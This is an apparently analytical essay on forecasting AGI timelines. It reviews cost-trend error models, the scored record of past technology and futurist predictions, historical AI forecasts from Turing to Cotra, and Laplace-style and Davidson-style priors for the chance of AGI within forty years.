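To make a forecast, we take the total change in *y* over the last *m* years, divide it by *m* to estimate the drift, and extend that drift *t* years ahead. The forecast can then miss because of new shocks, or because past shocks distorted the estimated drift. The *t* new shocks each have variance s², so together they contribute s²t. The estimated drift has a variance of s²/m, and because we multiply the drift by *t*, its error contributes s²t²/m. Adding them gives

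variance of the forecast error ≈ s²(t + t²/m)

Over short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks and grows with the square root of time. When the horizon is longer than the past record, misjudging the drift becomes the main source of error, which then grows almost in proportion to time.

For a forecast forty years ahead from forty years of data, each term in the brackets equals 40, so the standard deviation is *s* times the square root of 80, or about 8.9*s*. Solar modules have a volatility of about 0.15, which gives a standard deviation of 1.34. Since *y* is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^1.34, or about 3.8. The actual cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 3.8 of the forecast, and a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 15. With only ten years of past data, the factor for a two-in-three chance would rise from 3.8 to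 more than 8.

These figures are too optimistic, because in real data a good year tends to follow another good year, so shocks reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. Farmer and Lafond compared the simple formula with actual forecasts and found squared errors about twice as large as the formula implied. Their corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about 12.2*s* over forty years and raises the factor for solar modules from 3.8 to about 6.3.

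The table applies the corrected formula to four of their technologies, assuming that each has forty years of past data and that its drift and volatility stay the same. The last column converts the error into time by dividing it by the drift.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Volatility (s) | Forecast fall over forty years | Typical error either way | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
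| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | About 490 million times | 19 times | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | About 55 times | 6.3 times | 18 years |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | About 2.2 times | 2.7 times | 49 years |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 0.02 | About 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 12 years |

Transistors improve so quickly that a forecast error of a factor of 19 amounts to being about six years early or late. For aluminium, the error is larger than the trend itself, and under the model there is about a one-in-five chance that the metal will be more expensive in forty years than it is now. Forecasts are not always poor when progress is slow, and milk is one example.

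Technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises by about 0.76 for each unit of drift, and they suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns. DNA sequencing had the fastest drift and the highest volatility on their list, at 0.83. With only thirteen years of sequencing data, even the simple formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 50,000 in a forty-year forecast.

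The result is encouraging for the forty-year argument on cost. If computation keeps getting cheaper at roughly its historical rate, the random errors will be small compared with the trend. The more serious risk is that the rate will change, as it already has in several past decades.

### How well the model has been tested

Farmer and Lafond's error formula matched the errors well in 6,391 forecasts of past costs, with horizons of up to twenty years. Extending the test to 73 years, the longest horizon in their data, made little difference, but very few technologies have records that long. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast beyond about eleven years. These long-horizon errors come from few technologies, but they are a warning for anyone extrapolating over forty years.

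Their forecast for solar modules has done well so far. Modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and a fall of 10% a year would have brought that to about 30 cents by 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 cost at 26 cents, in slightly different dollars. They report that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% forecast ranges. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all of these studies, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which he also co-wrote, develops a version of the method for Wright's law.

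Farmer and Lafond were less accurate about how much solar energy people would use. In 2015 they noted that a simple extrapolation put solar at 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar panels supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people consume. Each doubling adds as much as all the previous growth combined, so extrapolating one doubling too far makes a forecast twice as high as it should be.

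### Limits and S-curves

Unlike the random walk, real costs often have a floor, because a product has several components and they do not all improve. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the cost of installing them has not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, installation makes up more of the total cost, so the total falls more and more slowly towards a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which could not be predicted from turbine prices alone.

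Physics also limits progress. Coal plants turn about a third of the heat in their fuel into electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that even doubling that share, which would be spectacular, would cut costs only as much as the cost of solar modules falls in about seven and a half years.

The usual picture of growth towards a limit is an S-curve. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes its standard form, logistic growth, in which a quantity *N* has an initial growth rate *r* and a ceiling *K*:

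growth of N per year = rN(1 − N/K)

While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, growth falls to zero.

An S-curve is hard to recognise from its early part. Suppose a technology is at 1% of its ceiling and doubling every two years. After seven years it is at 10% of the ceiling and still growing at about 90% of its original rate, a slowdown that ordinary volatility can easily hide. It reaches half the ceiling after 13 years and 99% after about 26, more than a decade before the end of a forty-year forecast.

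When one method's S-curve flattens, a new method can start another. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in chips and storage as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. Aircraft went through one such change, from piston engines to jets. The fastest piston-engined plane flew at 469 miles an hour in 1939, and by 2017 the piston-engine record for level flight had risen only to 532. Jets took over in the 1940s and by 1976 had raised the overall record to more than four times the 1939 figure. No third kind of engine has taken over from the jet since then.

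*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits a series of S-curves to AI, on the grounds that the field has had three booms and two slumps in seventy years. This describes the past better than a single curve would. But a forty-year forecast made this way depends largely on how many new curves the forecaster adds. The forecast will be a plateau if they add none and endless growth if they add one every decade.

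Progress may also come in steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied what the best products could do, rather than what they cost, using data on about 1.74 million electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they counted a substantial advance whenever the leading products improved by more than about 26% between one year of usable data and the next. They found that 78% of bursts of progress were over after one such year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average, although choosing periods that begin this way makes a high figure likely.

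They then tried to forecast the next advance for 204 capabilities. Adding information about competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not improve on forecasts based only on the history of the leading products. Yearly costs seem to move more smoothly than records. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data, perhaps because an average price combines many products while a record depends on only a few.

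### From a lower cost to a new ability

The cost studies all measured the price of something people could already buy. After inflation, a solar module cost about 2,330 times less in 2013 than in 1956. The lower price expanded its use from satellites to rooftops, but solar modules already produced electricity in 1956, so forecasters did not have to predict whether they would.

With AI, the ability itself is uncertain, because we cannot infer from the price of computation what a model trained with it will be able to do. Nagy and colleagues recognised a mild version of this problem in their own data, where a transistor on a modern chip and an early one sold separately each count as one unit but may perform quite differently.

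AGI has no price history to extrapolate, because nobody has sold a system that everyone agrees is AGI. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, *m* is therefore zero, and the term t²/m has no finite value.

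## How forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

A forecaster with no price history to extrapolate can still look at how well people have predicted new technologies decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that makes long-range forecasts about its own work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he found it difficult to learn much from the old forecasts, mostly because of how people had made them.

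### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" to be operating by 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

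Some of the precise forecasts were nearly right. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was a little under 6.2 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and it was about 370. Both quantities change slowly and already had long records, so these successes are little help in judging predictions of inventions.

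Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has judged well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. There is usually also no baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation. Without one, a high score may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions.

Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate rather than interesting, because most organisers had no plan to check their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever checked them.

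The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he began testing political experts in the 1980s. He fixed the possible answers in advance (a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same), so he could compare the experts with random guessing. Their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed, though people often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. When Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones.

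In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change, with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. Some foresight over decades therefore seems possible, but expertise in a field does not guarantee it.

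### What studies of technology forecasts found

The best-known list of old technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from remarkable and correct to baffling. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades, which Albright counted as accurate.

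The four best-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were for short and long human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and power. Computers, lasers and communications satellites already worked in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener mainly had to predict that they would become cheaper and more common. Nobody had made a person hibernate. (Engineers had dug craters with nuclear explosives, so a working demonstration was no guarantee of success.)

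Accuracy also varied widely by field. The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvement in computing components, a trend already visible in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of the supply of computation, but less useful for forecasts of AGI, which, like hibernation, has no working example that everyone accepts.

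Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered a weaker reading, since elsewhere they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He rejected it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

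In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that, of the nine attributes of past forecasts they examined, only the method and the time horizon reliably mattered for accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered the near future. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the study's random-guessing baseline. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study for the US Department of Defense, in which trend methods predicted the timing of events better than expert opinion did.

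Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. This counts against the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. However, researchers can measure a timing error exactly only after the event has happened, and the events in some of the most over-optimistic predictions have not happened yet.

The most favourable results come from military technology. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about the equipment armies would have by 2020, from missiles to unmanned vehicles. They judged the forecasts quite accurate, and in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how it is defined.

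Military forecasts have an advantage over forecasts of AGI. In an article for War on the Rocks, one of the two researchers explains that a major weapon takes about twenty years to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Much of the equipment of 2020 was therefore already in laboratories or on drawing boards when people predicted it, and governments were paying to develop it, so the forecasts partly described existing plans. Kott and Perconti also worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which gave them some interest in showing that planning works. They published their first scores two years before the forecasts came due.

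### Karnofsky, Luu and the record of futurists

Holden Karnofsky, whose own forecast has a median date about forty years away, wanted to know whether thoughtful people without special training could predict technology decades ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he concluded that they do moderately well. He had Arb Research, a small research firm, score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their fiction rather than for being right, so he was not selecting them for their accuracy.

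Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, ambiguous, or a near miss. The table shows the predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous predictions and near misses, while the last column counts them as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, Karnofsky's method | Share right, stricter method |
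|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one right and sixteen wrong among the predictions that Arb rated difficult.

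The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He scored the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough precise predictions. The best, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, with four correct predictions out of 59, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%.

Most of the gap between Karnofsky's figure of about 45% and Luu's of 10% or less exists because they assessed different people. Luu did not rescore all the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and he accepts that even under stricter rules the three would do significantly better than the futurists he assessed. But he would lower the three writers' scores, for two reasons.

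Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Arb did not separate near misses from ambiguous predictions, so under Luu's rule each author's score would fall between the last two columns of the table. Luu also does not score statements that could not be proved false. Arb marked Asimov as right for writing that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu would exclude that statement because "may" allows for either outcome.

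Even a plainly worded forecast can be hard to score. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, but Arb scored the prediction as wrong because it assumed Heinlein meant travel for large numbers of people. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to rescore one of Asimov's articles. The model's scores agreed with Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified.

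Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and estimates of his accuracy range from 3% to 86%. Kurzweil himself claimed 86%. His business partner Peter Diamandis repeated the claim, writing that 115 of 147 predictions had proved correct and another twelve "essentially correct". Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and put his accuracy at 7%.

Karnofsky used a different assessment, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). He reports that 52% of all their ratings were "false" and 12% were "true", and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects to pooling the ratings because volunteers could skip predictions, so some predictions received more ratings than others. He instead averages the ratings for each prediction, and finds that only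 three of the 105 have an average close enough to 1 to count as true.

A reply to Luu, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, excludes nine volunteers who skipped a lot and gets the same three. It also finds that "true" was the most common rating for 14 predictions, or 13%. The results differ because a few dissenters can shift an average a lot. For a prediction about cochlear implants, the most common rating was "true" but the average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers disagreed about what "widely used" meant. The reply adds that predicting an event for 2010 that happens in 2011 is a very different failure from predicting one that never happens, although a strict scorer marks both as wrong.

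Accuracy rates depend as much on how difficult the predictions were as on how strictly they were graded. Luu points out that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be boring ones, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would stop growth. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets he reports, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. This is a good way to win bets, but someone using it would never have predicted the personal computer until it was almost certain. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

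Karnofsky's modest claim holds under Luu's rules. Asimov and Clarke got a third or more of their long-range predictions right, and some of the correct ones were far from obvious. But these scores are much weaker evidence of whether people can predict dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in each author's average horizon. Only 25 of the 458 in the table were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Arb marked eleven of those right and seven wrong, and put the other seven in the middle group. An argument about a forty-year window depends on timing, and 25 predictions by three men are not much evidence about that.

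Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasters should do better than novelists, because they put in thousands of hours, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability does not help if the reasoning behind it is poor. In his comparison, the better forecasters knew their subject in detail. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. However, Luu chose these examples from memory, which favours people who turned out to be right, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, also an expert, wrongly said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

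### Forecasts of human-level AI

Turing made the first famous dated forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play it well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He estimated the storage by comparison with the brain, and calculated that about sixty programmers could finish the work in fifty years.

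In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for 10^9 binary digits could play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes of questioning. That storage is 125 megabytes, about the memory of a good home computer in 2000, but no program of that year could meet his standard. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games in which interrogators questioned both a person and a machine. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, interrogators chose correctly only 27% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 also met Turing's standard, but its largest version takes up about 6,500 times the storage he had allowed.

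Turing's fifty-year forecast for machine conversation was about 25 years too early, even though he had set a fairly easy test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine could pass with no questions barred, and Turing said it would take at least a hundred years. People who quote only the fifty-year forecast make him sound much more optimistic than he was.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He reasoned informally from early programs that could prove simple theorems and solve puzzles. Machines could not do all human work by 1985, and they still cannot more than sixty years after the forecast. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did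 not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

A group forecast from the same period was also too early. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The panel's median date for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990. No such machine existed in 1990 or 2000, and language models began to answer such questions well only in the 2020s. Their report also forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for 2000, a phrase Muehlhauser cites as an example of one too vague to score.

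Others in the field were less optimistic than Simon. In a survey of British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, almost everyone expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, with answers split roughly between twenty years, fifty years and longer. In a 2016 review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thought that people now often exaggerate how much hype there was even then. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly for commercial programs with narrow expertise, rather than machines as capable as people.

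Hans Moravec based his forecasts on computer hardware. He estimated how much computation the retina does by comparing it with programs that find edges and movement in images, then scaled this up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

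Both machines Moravec forecast arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from Apple computers that ran about 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million, and in 2020 Sony's PlayStation 5 reached that speed for $500. Neither came close to human-level intelligence. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but developers today must also train their models, which takes far more. Training GPT-4 at 10 trillion operations a second would take more than 60,000 years.

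In *Robot* (1999) Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 trillion operations a second. He expected robots roughly as clever as a lizard, able to do many kinds of chores, by about 2010, and robots that reasoned like people by about 2040. In 2010 households could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but not one that could do such a range of chores. Ajeya Cotra has said that Moravec was looking "super good", which is fair praise for his emphasis on computation, but his robots are well behind schedule.

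Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) used the same kind of extrapolation with a different estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computation by about 2019. A graphics card costing about $700 that year did roughly 11 trillion ordinary operations a second, less than a thousandth of his forecast. Lower-precision arithmetic would shrink the gap but not close it. Moravec's 1988 forecast came true early while Kurzweil's failed on much the same hardware, because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times higher.

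Kurzweil also forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Jones and Bergen's result suggests he was right about the five-minute version, though his bet on a much longer test is still open.

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report for Open Philanthropy was a more careful version of this approach. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She based her estimates on several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood to the computation done over all of evolution. She weighted these possibilities, then estimated when someone could afford each amount as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. In Karnofsky's summary, which Luu quotes, this gave a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about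 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Luu thinks Cotra's model makes a guess look like a calculation. The result depends heavily on how much cheaper computation will get, and he says that Cotra, who is not a chip specialist, had no good basis for that number. The model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if chips stop improving, and 88% if computation is unlimited and free. A commenter on *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, who discloses that he is married to Cotra, replies that seven orders of magnitude of extra hardware progress only raise the figure from 34% to 78%. Her report spreads the possible computing requirements over about twenty orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude of progress adds only about five percentage points. He is right that no single hardware assumption determines the whole forecast, but a range that wide means the biological comparisons narrowed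 the answer down very little.

None of Cotra's dates has passed yet, but in 2022 she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later thought that most of the report's disputed premises had held up well, including its emphasis on scale, but that its median date now looked about twenty years too late. He traced much of the error to algorithms, which had improved far faster than Cotra assumed. Transformative AI has not arrived, though, so Alexander could only compare her forecast with newer ones, and her original date could still prove more accurate if progress stalls.

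### Too early and too late

Some AI forecasts, unlike Simon's often-quoted ones, have been too pessimistic. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
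|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years |
| Computer meets Turing's five-minute standard (Turing, 1950) | About 50 years | About 75 years |
| $10 million computer reaches 10 trillion operations a second (Moravec, 1988) | 22 years | 15 years |
| $1,000 computer reaches the same speed (Moravec, 1988) | 42 years | 32 years |
| Computer beats a leading Go player (Hut, 1997) | 100 years or more | 19 years |

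These are famous forecasts rather than a fair sample, and Simon's prediction about all human work is left out because it has not yet come true. Still, Moravec's hardware forecasts were off by about a third or less, while Simon's chess forecast was too early by a factor of four and Hut's forecast was too late by a factor of five. Simon and Hut were both guessing how hard a task would be for a machine before anyone knew how to make a machine do it well, and anyone who forecasts AGI has to make the same kind of guess.

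Correcting today's forecasts for past optimism is therefore risky. A forecaster who learned from Simon's mistake to expect long delays would have predicted progress in Go poorly. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who led early criticism of AI, was right that its founders expected far too much too soon, but his arguments could not be used to predict the decade in which progress would speed up.

### Ten to fifty years away

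Many forecasters may have no basis for their dates. In his 2016 review, Muehlhauser suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, a range that includes forty-year forecasts. Less than ten years seems too soon when they see no clear path to the technology, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is some evidence that forecasters habitually place it about that far away. They found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. AI Impacts later traced their best-known claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, to a spreadsheet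 error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Muehlhauser also looked at a chart of published predictions of when AI would arrive, compiled by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Judging by eye, the median predicted date moved about one year later with each calendar year, so it stayed about the same number of years away. The chart does not represent opinion in general, because about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

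A date that keeps moving back does not prove that forecasters are guessing. Suppose someone believes that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year. Their median date is about 34 years away today and, if AGI has not arrived in a decade, will still be about 34 years away then, even though they have not changed their mind or made a mistake. Muehlhauser suggested comparing old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers, to see whether people gave the same range for those.

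Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 30 years away in 2020 and about 18 years away in 2022. A forecaster who gave 30 years out of habit would have given the same answer both times. Cotra had a model whose assumptions she could compare with new evidence, and she changed her date when the assumptions looked wrong.

Muehlhauser found that people rarely changed their forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, even when he changed their minds about part of their reasoning, such as the lesson of past failures. He suspected that their forecasts had not come from that reasoning, and that the same might be true of his own. In 2016 he was 70% confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away.

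## From the length of a window to a probability

Instead of guessing a date, a forecaster can assume a chance of AGI in each year and work out what it implies for forty years. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, *p*. The probability that AGI does not arrive in any of the next *T* years is then (1 − p)^T. So

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Hazard rate | Chance within ten years | Chance within forty years |
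|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |

Over a long window, a small yearly chance can become a large cumulative one. Someone could think AGI unlikely in any given year and still expect it within forty years. The formula can also convert a forty-year forecast into a yearly rate. A 50% chance of AGI by 2066 implies an average hazard rate of about 1.7% a year, and a 90% chance implies about 5.6%.

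Nobody knows *p*, however. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual hazard rate is either 0.1% or 5% and considers both equally likely. The chance of AGI within forty years is 4% at the low rate and 87% at the high rate, so the forecaster should average the two and estimate 46%. Averaging the rates instead gives 2.55% a year, which overstates the forty-year chance at 64%. If forty years then pass without AGI, the forecaster should lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to 12%.

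### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He started by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. We can do the same for AGI, counting each year as a trial that either succeeds or fails.

To find the chance of *n* failures in a row, we average (1 − p)^n over all values of *p*:

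∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of *n* + *T* failures in a row is 1/(n + T + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *T* more failures after *n* have already happened, and subtracting that from 1 gives

chance of success in the next T trials = T/(n + T + 1)

Researchers usually date the start of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 the field had gone seventy years without AGI. By Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next forty years is 40/111, or about 36%. The chance falls with each year that passes without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by 2066, the chance for the forty years after that will be 40/151, or about 26%.

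The rule gives probabilities that are far too high at the start of a field. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

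Both problems come from treating all values of *p* as equally likely. A yearly chance between 50% and 51% then gets as much weight as one between 0% and 1%, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Seventy years of failure only partly correct this early optimism. Davidson compares the reasoning to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month. We know that most buildings last much longer, and Laplace's rule ignores such knowledge.

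### A lower first-trial probability

Laplace's rule gives the same answers as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson calls these "virtual" observations and changes their number. One virtual success and 299 virtual failures give a first-trial probability of 1/300. In general, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*,

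chance of success in the next trial, after n failures = 1/(N + n)

chance of success in the next T trials = T/(N + n + T − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *N* at 300, the chance of AGI in the forty years from 2026 is 40/409, or about 10%. The table applies the formula to other values of *N* and shows what each would have implied in 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first forty years, from 1956 | Chance in the next forty years, from 2026 |
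|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 36% |
| 1/50 | 45% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 19% |
| 1/300 | 12% | 10% |
| 1/1000 | 4% | 4% |

The table shows why researchers' seventy years of failure to build AGI are a weak argument that it is unlikely soon. Those failures count heavily against an expectation of quick success, but they hardly change the view of someone who already expected the work to take many centuries. Anyone who now gives AGI a 4% chance in forty years must have thought it extremely hard from the beginning, and needs to justify that initial view.

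Davidson looked for such reasons in four reference classes. He thinks the most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. If that were typical, the first-trial probability would be about 1/76. But the list leaves out the fields that failed. His more conservative reading is a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of effort, which gives 1/300.

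The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts found that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of solving any given notable open conjecture each year, but Davidson gives this class the least weight because building AGI is not much like proving a theorem. He also considered how often a technology has transformed work and society. He calculates that if this has happened twice, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130.

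Davidson uses his last reference class to check whether his method gives probabilities that are too high. Scientists are trying to build several transformative technologies at once, and a high first-trial probability for each would imply that such technologies arrive often. If scientists are pursuing ten and we expect fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade on average, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/100. Davidson calls all four of his arguments fairly weak. He prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which corresponds to a probability of 4% to 19% over the forty years from 2026.

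His other settings matter less. Using half a virtual success makes the estimate fall faster after each failure and lowers the forty-year figure from 10% to 8%. Starting the count in 2000, when Davidson thinks computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, removes 44 failures and raises the figure to 11%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to avoid work, adds the equivalent of only about 140 to 220 modern years before 1956 by his estimate, because he argues that ancient years should count for less when technology advanced so slowly.

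### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of progress, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. We could instead assume that each unit of effort, such as one researcher working for a year, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

Suppose that effort has long grown at a steady rate *g*, and that researchers now put in *r* units a year. All their past effort adds up to *r*/*g*. Over the next *T* years they will put in r(e^(gT) − 1)/g, so

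future effort ÷ past effort = e^(gT) − 1

If effort grows 4% a year, the field will receive about 4 times as much effort over the next forty years as it has in its whole history. At 10%, it will receive about 54 times as much, so 98% of all the effort made by 2066 is still to come.

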